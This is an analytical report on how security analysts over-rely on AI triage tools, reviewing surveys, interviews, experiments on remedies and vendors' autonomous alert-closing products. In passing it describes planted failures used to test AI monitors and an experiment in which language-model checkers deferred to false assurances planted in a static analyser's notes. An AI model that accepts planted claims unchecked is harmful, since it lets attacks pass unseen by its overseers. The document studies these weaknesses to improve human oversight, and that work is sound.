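Tilbury and Flowerday analysed the answers with partial least squares structural equation modelling (PLS-SEM). This method suits questionnaires in which several questions measure one underlying attitude. The researcher combines the answers to related questions into a weighted score, and draws arrows between the scores to represent a theory. The software then estimates how strong each arrow is. With two explanatory scores, the central equation looks like an ordinary regression:

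preference = β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + error

Each β is the expected change in preference when its score rises by one unit and the other score stays the same. The method finds the weights with which the scores account for the most variation in the outcome.

A model like this can show which answers go together and how strongly, but not which causes which, because the researcher chooses the direction of each arrow. For example, a model might have an arrow from trust in automation to a preference for automation. But analysts who already prefer automation may justify their preference by saying they trust it, and a survey conducted at one time would fit that explanation just as well. A large sample doesn't solve this problem. With 720 people, a correlation of about 0.07 is statistically significant, though it accounts for only half a percent of the variation. The model also can't show what analysts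 would do with a wrong verdict, because the survey asked about preferences.

This is in some tension with the researchers' earlier paper, *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024), which argued for keeping experienced and alert analysts at the core of the work to guard against automation bias. The two papers don't contradict each other, since the best arrangement may be one that analysts dislike. But people may put little effort into a reviewing job they never wanted. The later paper recommends introducing automation gradually so that analysts will accept it, which addresses their dislike but not the errors.

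### Over-reliance as the practitioners' greatest worry

Interviews give a better idea of why shared work might trouble analysts. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations about language models in security operations centres, for an average of 79 minutes each. All had used such models. Only seven were analysts, and the rest were security engineers, managers, or red teamers, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

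Towards the end of each interview, participants rated the impact and likelihood of five risks: hallucinations (false statements made up by the model), bias, a decline in the model's performance over time, over-reliance and data leaks. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because participants feared it could lead to missed attacks. One manager said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," comparing the model with older tools that had swamped analysts with false alarms.

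The researchers supplied the list of risks, so the ranking doesn't show that over-reliance would have come first in an open discussion. They also defined it as "excessive" dependence that may reduce "necessary" oversight, and the word "excessive" makes it hard to rate the risk as low. However, the subject also came up when participants discussed who controls the use of AI. One manager described how people who have had good experiences with a model skip a review because it is easier, then keep skipping it, until the model is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

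A few participants admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. Thurner and colleagues grouped the explanations into seven human causes:

| Cause | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | People who know less about a subject trust suggestions more |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
| Normalisation | As trust grows, people drift into accepting output uncritically |
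| Time pressure | Accepting the output is a shortcut under a heavy workload |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted people have less capacity for critical thought |
| Presentation bias | A wrong explanation can still be logical and coherent |
| Identification | People feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI |

Other evidence supports some of the participants' theories better than others. Non-experts in one experiment followed confidently worded verdicts more often, which fits presentation bias. Malamas and Koutras saw growing acceptance in some of their participants, which resembles normalisation. The evidence on expertise is less favourable. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught more of the attacks than their seniors did. Some of Thurner's participants believed that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. If they are right,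 juniors can't reliably spot errors in the tools that many consider most useful to them.

The last cause may help explain the results of the survey of 720 analysts. An analyst is clearly responsible for a job she does alone, and not for one the software does alone. When they share a job, she may have to answer for a conclusion she didn't reach. One security chief in the interviews asked whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake, and thought customers would demand accountability whatever technology was used. This explanation is a guess, because neither study tested it.

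### Wanting the tool to overreact

More than half of the practitioners thought that language models should lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. The decision threshold supports favouring false positives whenever a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm. Doing so also means that fewer attacks are labelled benign, which was the most dangerous error in the phishing trial.

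Whether this works depends on how many extra alarms it causes. For example, a tool checking 10,000 events that include 10 attacks might catch 7 of them and raise 100 false alarms. On a more sensitive setting, it might catch 9 and raise 300. Analysts would then have 202 more alerts to check. At half an hour each, that is 101 hours of work for two more attacks, or about 50 hours per attack. This is worthwhile for a serious intrusion if the team has the hours. If it doesn't, analysts will have to hurry, and the extra alarms could make them less careful, since practitioners listed time pressure and fatigue among the reasons for over-reliance.

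Leaving the final check to people also assumes that they will reject the false alarms, but about half the analysts in the phishing trial did not.

The preference makes most sense for alerts that a person will read, and less for actions that the software takes by itself. One manager found it a nuisance that a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft, but pointed out that isolating a critical server by mistake would disrupt the business. One analyst considered automated responses too risky. Another thought delay was the greater danger, since an administrator could unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. They may have been thinking of different actions, because unlocking an account is much easier than restarting a factory.

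### What practitioners write when nobody interviews them

Online discussions avoid the problem of an interviewer suggesting the topic. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 posts about language models in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all came from Reddit's largest cybersecurity forum. The researchers counted favourable and unfavourable opinions on six topics:

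| Topic | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 174 | 97 |
| Efficiency | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Autonomy | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

The posters liked what the tools could do and how fast they worked, but didn't trust them to work alone. Only five posts described handing whole classes of routine work to a fully autonomous system. Most interview participants also wanted assistance rather than automation.

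Over-reliance was the greatest risk in the interviews, but it isn't one of the six topics. Posters complained that the tools were wrong, leaked data or cost too much, which are all faults in the product. The researchers were classifying opinions about tools, so complaints about users may have been harder to fit in. Still, the contrast suggests that people may worry about deferring to the tools mostly when prompted.

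The two groups also seem to want opposite things from a tool. Thurner's participants wanted it to err towards false alarms, while 18 of the Reddit posts praised language models for sorting alerts accurately or removing false ones. One poster described a system that reduces half a million alerts and events a month to one to three relevant alerts a day, so at most about 90 a month reach a person. The poster also said the system found things that people had missed. That may well be true, but nobody could check more than a tiny fraction of the rest, so any attacks among them would probably stay hidden. People notice the relief of a short queue every day, but may think about missed attacks only when an interviewer brings them up.

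Such a system also has more autonomy than its users may realise. Several posters would not let software take action, such as disabling an account. Yet one team lets a model assess its noisiest low-impact alerts and sends only the outliers to a person. Closing an alert may not feel like an action because it changes nothing on the network, but it means deciding that no attack is under way.

Another poster, who claimed to be a senior analyst, reported that a language model had cut the average time to triage an alert from around 45 minutes to less than two. The team doesn't let the model take actions, and its motto is to trust but verify. If the two minutes include verification, an analyst could read the model's summary and look at one or two pieces of evidence, but could hardly repeat an investigation that used to take 45 minutes. Some posters, however, thought that checking took too long. One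 said that their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents.

Nath and colleagues couldn't verify anyone's job, and Reddit users may be keener on new technology than most security staff. The table also counts opinions rather than errors.

Even so, the posts include people whom a vendor would miss if it surveyed only its current customers. Twenty posts described trying a product and deciding against it, mainly because of poor performance or cost. A high approval rate from a vendor-sponsored survey is therefore mostly evidence that customers who stayed are satisfied, and it doesn't measure whether they catch the product's mistakes.

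### Why people who fear over-reliance may still defer

An analyst can consistently believe that over-reliance is dangerous and still accept the verdict on the screen. If a tool's benign verdicts are right 99 percent of the time, accepting any one of them is fairly safe. But an analyst who accepts 200 has an 87 percent chance of letting through at least one attack (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), assuming the errors are independent. She thinks about all 200 when interviewed but sees them one at a time at work.

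A senior analyst who says people defer to automated advice because they lack expertise may also be thinking of her juniors, which makes the explanation comfortable for her. The decision to defer may not be entirely hers, either. Many of Thurner's participants described strong competitive pressure to adopt language models despite their doubts. A manager who buys a tool to save time will probably expect it to do so, and careful checking uses up the time saved.

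Practitioners do not always use the safeguards they favour. Nearly all of Thurner's participants mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up relevant documents before it answers, as a way to reduce errors, but only one had used it. Participants recommended running models on the organisation's own machines to prevent leaks, but 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services at work. One security chief said that employees had forwarded data to their private email accounts to put it into ChatGPT. The participants knew the risks well, and some of the gaps were due to a lack of data, money or staff.

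Checking is harder to assess in this way. A participant can say with confidence whether her organisation uses a cloud service, but she probably can't say how many of last month's verdicts she checked properly. Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they check, although the researchers promised anonymity and told them that nobody would judge their practices. Anonymity makes it easier to admit to a skipped check, but a participant may still have forgotten skipping it, or may count a glance at the model's summary as a check.

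People are least able to report the errors that matter most. An analyst can't describe a time she believed a false claim unless somebody later told her it was false. If she remembers catching ten errors, her memories would be the same whether there were ten errors to catch or a hundred.

Researchers could measure how far analysts' accounts of checking differ from their behaviour. They could ask an analyst how many of her last 20 benign verdicts she checked against the original evidence, then count in the log how many times she opened it. If she says 15 and the log shows four, a survey of her colleagues' habits will need a large correction. This comparison would not show whether she would have recognised an attack in the evidence she opened. To test that, researchers need cases where they know the right answer.

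## Tested ways to reduce over-reliance

Cases with known answers can also show whether a remedy for over-reliance works. It should make people reject more of a tool's wrong advice without making them reject much more of its right advice. Suppose 5 of a tool's 100 verdicts are wrong. A remedy that raises the rejection of wrong verdicts from 50 to 70 percent catches one more error. If it also raises the rejection of right verdicts from 10 to 15 percent, it creates nearly five new errors. Security teams may accept this trade-off if a missed attack would do enough damage. Few experiments on remedies have used security analysts, so much of the evidence comes from medicine and general decision tasks.

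### Confidence scores that match accuracy

A tool's confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right. For example, about 70 percent of the alerts it scores at 70 percent should be real attacks. If calibration is poor, developers can compare past scores with actual outcomes and adjust the scores without changing the detector. They hope people will then accept verdicts with high confidence scores and check those with low ones.

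The January 2026 study of trust signals by Chowdhury and Tanvir appears to support this strongly. It applied three rules to a public set of network records. With the simpler of its two detection models, the results were:

| Rule for investigating an alert | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original score of at least 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Original score of at least 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 |
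| Calibrated score of at least 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 |

This simulation used fixed thresholds instead of analysts, so the results don't show how people respond to a confidence score. They also don't separate the effect of calibration from that of the much lower threshold. A safety rule sends uncertain alerts for investigation even if they fall below the threshold, but it never has an effect because the study defines "uncertain" as a score between 45 and 55 percent, which is already above the threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners but left it for future work.

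Studies with people are less encouraging. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which showing an AI's confidence in each case helped people calibrate their trust but did not improve their performance. Raees and Papangelis list uncertainty displays among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. This may be because a low confidence score helps only if the person can do better than the tool on that case. For example, an analyst who finds the same emails difficult gains little from learning that the tool is unsure about them.

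High confidence can also make people reject AI advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether written statements were truthful after seeing a made-up AI verdict and its confidence level. They wrongly rejected confident accusations of lying. Analysts might react similarly to a confident alert that accuses a colleague of stealing data, though the experiment did not involve security alerts.

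Even when scores are perfectly calibrated, one in a hundred verdicts scored at 99 percent will be wrong, and the high score gives people a good reason not to check that verdict.

### Explanations and the effort of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats the decision to check as weighing effort against benefit, much as Herley treated the decision to follow advice. If 5 percent of verdicts are wrong and each error wastes two hours, a check is worth up to six minutes. An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes checking take less time than that.

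*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. When checking is hard, an explanation may only make people more confident. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were right 49.8 percent of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8 percent after also seeing its explanation, but the explanation raised their confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found no rise in confidence from explanations of either the AI's verdict or its uncertainty.

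In one of the larger tests with professionals, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Some worked unaided, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the unaided group and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only the diagnosis.

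Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses don't support this well:

| Format | Model's diagnosis was correct | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% |

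The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it, so the benefit must have come mainly from cases where the diagnosis was right. Part of the benefit may be due to the model, which diagnosed 16 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it didn't. One analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured the reasoning, but another, limited to cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, found no significant benefit from it. The list is a clearer warning, because radiologists who saw it were the most likely to accept a wrong first answer, even though it seems to invite people to consider alternatives.

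In security, the small experiment by Rajhans also measured the time and effort that each style of explanation required:

| Presentation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Short written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar that expands into reasons | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

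Each person judged only four alerts in each format, so the gap between the best and worst formats is less than one alert per person. Everyone was given an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four formats is better than no explanation. Microsoft's phishing trial can't show this either, because the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts also saw Bono's accuracy figures and a brief rationale, and the effects of the three can't be separated.

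The effort of checking also depends on the tool's verdict. If the tool flags an email as malicious because a link leads to an unfamiliar address, an analyst can check the link in seconds. If it labels the email harmless because it found nothing suspicious, she would have to search the whole email herself to be sure. Explanations are therefore likely to be least useful for benign verdicts, where analysts in the phishing trial deferred the most. Ndichu and colleagues add that explanations in SOCs often fit badly into analysts' existing tools, describe a model's inputs in terms that analysts don't use, and slow down live investigations.

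A tool can also present evidence without a verdict. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that picks out the information most relevant to an alert and shows how it counts for and against each type of attack. Thirteen people who were not SOC analysts classified network events 21 percent more accurately and 24 percent faster with its help. They had no verdict to copy, but they could still rely too much on the assistant's choice of evidence. The study is small, and the assistant learned from simulated analysts which information to pick. Withholding the verdict can also lead to worse decisions if the tool is usually better than the person.

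### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. They may have to commit to their own answer first, wait for the AI's recommendation, or explain why the recommendation might be wrong. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve a similar purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three "forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think about an AI's advice before accepting it. The experiment, with 199 people, compared these designs with two standard kinds of explanation and with no AI. Forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than the explanations did, but it helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking. That is a drawback if people who dislike such thinking are also the most inclined to accept advice.

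Cognitive forcing can hurt when the AI is right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* points out that it reduced people's reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones. Singh and colleagues warn that it could cause under-reliance, especially among experienced analysts. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people also tended to find the most effective designs frustrating and cumbersome.

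Forcing doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. Perhaps people struggle to defend a first answer when they have little solid evidence for it. Phishing emails usually give an analyst more to check, so forcing may work better there, but none of these experiments tested that.

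The main drawback in a SOC would be the time required. In the invented queue of 100 reported emails, an analyst who spent two minutes judging each of the 89 closed alerts before seeing the agent's verdict would need about three hours. A manager could limit this step to a sample of alerts, or to actions that are hard to undo. If the manager doesn't allow time for it, analysts will probably enter a quick guess to get to the verdict.

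### Time pressure and experience

A pathology study gives some idea of what happens when experts have to hurry. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. A ten-second countdown put them under time pressure for half of the images.

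Participants' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the AI's advice. But in 38 of 560 aided judgements (7 percent), a participant who had been on the correct side of an important medical threshold switched to the wrong side, in line with the AI. In 29 others, the AI's advice led a participant to switch to the correct side. The 7 percent understates how often participants abandoned a correct answer when the AI was wrong, because the 560 include many cases in which the AI was right or the first answer was already wrong. However, some participants would have changed their answers after two weeks even without advice.

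Time pressure made these harmful changes worse but not more frequent, with 19 in each condition. The wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points under pressure and 19 without it. Average reliance, on a scale similar to the weight of advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Applying this to a SOC is speculative, since an analyst usually makes a yes/no decision that can't be wrong by degrees. If it does apply, a busy SOC might see about as many mistaken approvals as a quiet one, but with larger consequences.

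More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Across four experience groups, from under 5 years to over 15, reliance was 0.06 lower on the same scale with each step up. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a stronger test by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists reading mammograms. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Experience reduced the drop, but not nearly enough to make experts a reliable safeguard. Seniority may help even less in a SOC, given the results of Microsoft's phishing trial.

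### Planted test cases

A supervisor can plant cases with known answers among the real ones to measure how well reviewers catch errors. This may also improve reviewers' performance by making a rare problem seem more common.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10 percent of the ordinary displays contained one. In one block of trials, the researchers added 50 test displays to 250 ordinary ones and told the students after each test whether they had missed a T. The students then found significantly more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, while false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. Besides the time they spent on the tests, they took 8 percent longer to decide that a display contained no T.

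Later experiments in the series suggest that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone. The benefit was largest for the kind of target that appeared most often in the tests. A SOC that planted only fake login pages might therefore make its analysts better at spotting those pages but little better at spotting fraudulent invoices.

Planting attacks could increase false alarms. In the phishing trial, an analyst needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 4.75 to justify contradicting a benign verdict. If a manager added three planted attacks to every 20 emails with benign verdicts, and missing one counted as much as missing a real attack, she would need a ratio of only about 1.2. She would catch more real attacks but also flag more harmless emails. The students' false alarms stayed low, but a T is much easier to recognise with certainty than a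 phishing email.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes airport software that projects pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, giving screeners regular feedback on a danger they almost never see. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take extra training, according to Becker and colleagues. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that laboratories that test patients' samples must also process samples whose known results are withheld from them. Apollo Research has planted failures to test the AI monitors that watch other AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

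Tests that plant errors in an AI's output should measure whether reviewers change their decisions as well as whether they notice the errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after wrong AI output (21 percent) than after correct output (17 percent).

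Managers would also need many planted cases to judge one person. An analyst who catches 80 percent of attacks in the long run could easily catch as few as six or as many as ten in a set of ten. With 100 cases spread across a team, the margin of error for the team's catch rate is about eight percentage points.

### Training on the tool's failures

Warning people that a tool can fail doesn't reliably stop them from over-relying on it. Skitka warned the students in the flight simulation, but they still followed most of the wrong directives. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which both experts and novices monitored automation too little, especially when it was highly reliable. In one experiment, people detected more failures when the automation failed more often, but still fewer than when they did the task manually.

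Training can show people examples of each kind of error. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, for example, the experimenter introduced a mine-detection system by showing participants sonar images of a mine it had found, one it had missed and a false alarm.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested several introductions to a skin-cancer tool with 418 members of the British public. Some participants saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions. Another group also learned that rotating or blurring an image could change the tool's answer. This version had a small effect on how well participants' ratings of individual predictions matched the tool's real performance, though this depended on the measure. It made no difference whether the examples were favourable or unfavourable. Ratings didn't become better calibrated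 over 15 cases, which isn't surprising, because participants never saw the true diagnoses.

The study measured ratings of trust and accuracy, but didn't test whether people rejected wrong predictions. It is therefore weak evidence for or against failure training for analysts, which could use a tool's confirmed mistakes on their own network. Such training would be most useful if it taught analysts which cases the tool gets wrong. For example, an analyst who learns that the agent often misses invoices sent from a real supplier's hijacked account knows to look for them. Telling her only that the agent is 95 percent accurate would give her a reason to accept its next verdict.

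### Personal accountability

Making people answer for their decisions could encourage them to check more carefully. Becker and colleagues mention an experiment in which filming people improved their detection of targets overall but didn't reduce the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. This is only indirect evidence, because being filmed is a mild form of accountability and the participants had no automated advice to follow.

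The effect probably depends on what people are held accountable for. If a manager asks for an explanation only when an analyst contradicts the tool, agreeing becomes the safer choice. Punishing only missed attacks encourages analysts to call everything malicious. Requiring analysts to give a short reason whether they accept or reject the tool's advice would avoid the first problem and would also be a form of cognitive forcing. However, it would add work to every case, and analysts could satisfy the rule by copying the tool's explanation.

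### A second AI as the checker

A second AI could check far more verdicts than a person could, but it may also defer to the first tool. In October 2026, Liu and Gao's *Trusting the Tool* tested this with language models that examined code for security flaws. Each model also received notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. The researchers planted false assurances that a missing safety check was present and false alarms that an existing check was missing. They compared the models' verdicts after these false notes with their verdicts after true notes about the same parts of the code.

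False assurances reduced accuracy the most. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75 percent of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64 percent when given false assurances. In a planned replication with seven other models, four lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and they helped deepseek-chat, which searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

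The models seem to have deferred mainly because they didn't check the claims. deepseek-chat disputed at least 80 percent of false alarms but only about 28 percent of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted the two kinds almost equally often (79 and 76 percent). The analysts in the phishing trial showed a similar pattern, although they had been given a good reason to trust benign verdicts.

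Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. The results for four of them, using deepseek-chat on flawed code with false assurances, were:

| Remedy | Change in flaws found |
|---|---|
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | 64% to 82% at first, but only 38% to 45% on new code (could be chance) |
| Judge the code first, then see the notes | Up 5 points |
| Check claims separately and hide those refuted | Up 6 points |
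| Check claims separately and show which ones the code contradicts | 59% to 72%, and 54% to 66% on new code |

Rewording worked very well on the code used to select it, but less well on other code. Removing the assurances altogether didn't help, and it led the model to find fewer flaws when the notes were true. Only separate checking with the refutations shown passed a test on new code with the hypothesis fixed in advance. It did no measurable harm when the notes were true, but it roughly doubled the number of calls to the model. For a second model, Alibaba's qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

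The checker can also reject true concerns about the code. When deepseek-chat did the checking, it rejected 45 percent of them, so a company that used it to filter alarms might lose many real ones. All the models came from four Chinese companies, and most ran with their reasoning mode off. Each model received one function at a time, with false notes that a careful reader could refute from the code alone. Models investigating a whole network could do better, because they can gather more evidence, or worse, because an assurance about a network is harder to disprove.

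The table below compares the remedies. Its ratings for under-reliance are partly a judgement, because many of the experiments didn't measure how often people rejected correct advice.

| Remedy | Evidence | Reviewer time | Risk of under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence scores | Better-matched trust but no better performance in a general task; simulation only in alert triage | Very little | Moderate, if low scores lead people to dismiss right advice |
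| Explanations | Mixed; they help when checking is easy | Some reading | Low; greater acceptance of wrong advice is the larger risk |
| Evidence without a verdict | Better accuracy in one security test with 13 non-experts | 24 percent less in that test | High, if the tool is usually better than the reviewer |
| Deciding first | Less over-reliance in general tasks; failed in psychiatric risk decisions | High | High; people also followed right advice less |
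| Planted test cases | Better detection of rare targets in the laboratory, mainly targets like those planted | Moderate and continuing | Moderate, if attacks come to seem too common |
| Failure training | Small, inconsistent effect on lay people's ratings | Occasional sessions | Uncertain; lower if the training is specific |
| Personal accountability | Indirect; filming helped overall but not with rare targets | Depends on the records required | Depends on which errors managers punish |
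| Separate checking by a second AI | Clear gain for one of two models on code; no human reviewers | Little, but more computing | Moderate; the checker also refuted true concerns |

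## Human oversight of AI defenders in the light of the evidence

Explanations, planted tests and requiring people to give their own answer first can help only with alerts that a person opens. Which alerts people open depends on how a company sets up its AI defender, and the products on sale in 2026 leave much of that choice to the company.

### What AI defenders may do alone

Microsoft's triage agent closes alerts without asking anyone if it judges them harmless. It started with reported emails, but Microsoft now lists dozens of types of cloud and identity alerts that a preview version can handle, including signs that someone has tampered with logs or switched off security tools. Wrongly closing one of these could do more damage than wrongly closing a reported email, because the alert may be the only trace of an attacker who is already inside. Microsoft's description of the agent's performance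 page lists daily activity, average triage time and computing capacity used, but no error rate.

Microsoft says its attack disruption feature, which also acts without approval, can disable a user's account, block addresses and, in preview, isolate a device from the network for a limited time. The company puts the precision of the detectors behind these actions at 99 percent or higher, so at most about one containment in a hundred should be a mistake. Precision doesn't measure how many attacks the detectors miss.

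CrowdStrike has chosen a more cautious default. According to its *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions until a customer configures them, and its prebuilt agents only produce information, summaries and recommendations. Customers can then set each action to run automatically or wait for approval.

Google's agent investigates an alert, usually in about a minute, and gives a verdict with a confidence level. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* says it ends the investigation early if the alert looks low-risk. The response then depends on the customer's playbooks, which are scripts for handling alerts. In an example from Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases*, a malicious verdict triggers a playbook to isolate a computer, and the analyst then finds the isolation either awaiting approval or already complete. Google Cloud's *Reinventing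 the SOC with Agentic AI* promises to keep a person in the loop for final decisions, which is hard to reconcile with isolation that is complete before the analyst sees it. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* notes that Google's announcement gave neither false positive rates nor detailed criteria for when containment needs approval.

| Product | What it does alone | What people do |
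|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's triage agent | Closes alerts it judges harmless | Investigate the alerts it leaves open |
| Microsoft's attack disruption | Disables accounts and isolates devices | Exempt assets beforehand, undo actions afterwards |
| CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI | Gives verdicts and recommendations, by default | Choose which actions may run without approval |
| Google's triage agent | Investigates and gives a verdict | Write the playbooks and follow up |

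Smaller companies sell similar products. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes one that automatically contains threats to user accounts when its confidence is high.

An AI agent can have a high advertised accuracy and still miss many attacks. CrowdStrike advertises over 98 percent accuracy for its triage, meaning that the verdicts match those of its own expert team. If 50 of 1,000 detections were real attacks, an agent that disagreed with the experts on 20 detections would score 98 percent. If all 20 were attacks it had called harmless, it would have missed 40 percent of the attacks. CrowdStrike doesn't say that this happens, but its figure doesn't rule it out.

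### The arrangements compared

Bono's phishing trial allows a rough comparison of ways to organise review. Analysts who could see the agent's verdicts confirmed 88 percent of the attacks it had flagged, but caught 54 percent of those it had called harmless. Analysts who saw no verdicts caught 83 percent of the attacks the agent had called harmless.

Suppose employees report 100 emails, 20 of them phishing, which is the proportion in the trial. The agent flags 16 of the 20 attacks along with 4 harmless emails, and closes the other 80 alerts. If analysts review only the flagged emails, the share of attacks caught is

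0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70

If they also review the closed alerts with the benign verdict on screen, it is

0.70 + 0.20 × 0.54 = 0.81

If analysts judge the closed alerts independently, without seeing the verdict, it is

0.70 + 0.20 × 0.83 = 0.87

The table adds false alarms, reviewer time, and the share caught if attackers learn to get half their emails past the agent.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught if the agent flags 80% | Attacks caught if it flags 50% | False alarms per 100 emails | Reviewer minutes per 100 emails |
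|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every verdict | 80% | 50% | 4 | 0 |
| Review malicious verdicts only | 70% | 44% | 2 | 56 |
| The same, plus independent review of a random tenth of closed alerts | 72% | 48% | 5 | 75 |
| Review every verdict, with the verdict on screen | 81% | 71% | 13 | 200 |
| Review malicious verdicts, and judge closed alerts independently | 87% | 86% | 29 | 246 |
| Work without the agent | about 82% | about 82% | 29 | 230 |

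The times are Bono's averages, interpreted here as minutes, for an agent that flags 80 percent. A flagged email takes 2.8 minutes, a closed one with the verdict showing takes 1.8, and one judged independently takes about 2.4. These times exclude any work that follows a malicious verdict.

The calculation assumes that analysts' error rates stay the same regardless of the agent's catch rate or how rare attacks are. This probably makes independent review look better than it is, because only 5 percent of the closed alerts are attacks, and the agent's real misses may be harder to spot than the planted ones. Because each analyst reviewed only one such attack, the estimates are imprecise, and the true values could be anywhere from about 41 to 67 percent for the 54 percent figure and about 73 to 93 percent for the 83 percent figure.

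Even allowing for those limits, the result for reviewing every verdict is surprising. This option is the closest in the table to the usual idea of human approval, and it takes over three hours. Yet analysts catch about as many attacks as they would by accepting all the agent's verdicts, and they raise three times as many false alarms. They catch some attacks that the agent missed but dismiss nearly as many that it caught.

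Human review looks much more useful when the agent is doing badly. If the agent flags only half of the attacks, reviewing every verdict raises the share caught from 50 to 71 percent, and independent review of the closed alerts raises it to 86 percent. A company that measures how much its reviewers help in an ordinary month may therefore conclude that it hardly needs them.

### Microsoft's case for leaving closed alerts unread

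Bono argues that analysts needn't review emails the agent has classified as harmless. Analysts usually agree with the agent, so their review adds little protection and takes a good deal of time. Bono calls this arrangement an optimal balance between productivity and protection.

The argument about agreement doesn't support that conclusion. Analysts agreed with wrong benign verdicts because they could see them, and analysts who couldn't see the verdicts caught most of the same attacks. This is a reason to hide the verdict from reviewers, at least until they have judged the email. Even with the verdict on screen, analysts caught more than half of the attacks the agent missed.

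This would matter less if the agent missed very few phishing emails. It made no errors on the trial's 93 emails, but only 11 of those were phishing, and an agent that catches 76 percent of attacks would get all 11 right about one time in twenty. Bono says that 80 percent precision and recall is close to what Microsoft measures internally on large random samples. At 80 percent recall, the agent wrongly closes about one in five of the phishing emails that employees report.

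The argument about time is better. In the example, reviewing the flagged emails takes about four minutes for each attack confirmed. Independent review of the closed alerts takes nearly an hour for each extra attack found, and produces about eight false alarms per attack. If each false alarm takes another half an hour to deal with, the total is around five hours per attack. Phishing made up only about 12 percent of Microsoft's sample of real reports, and at that rate the total rises to about nine hours.

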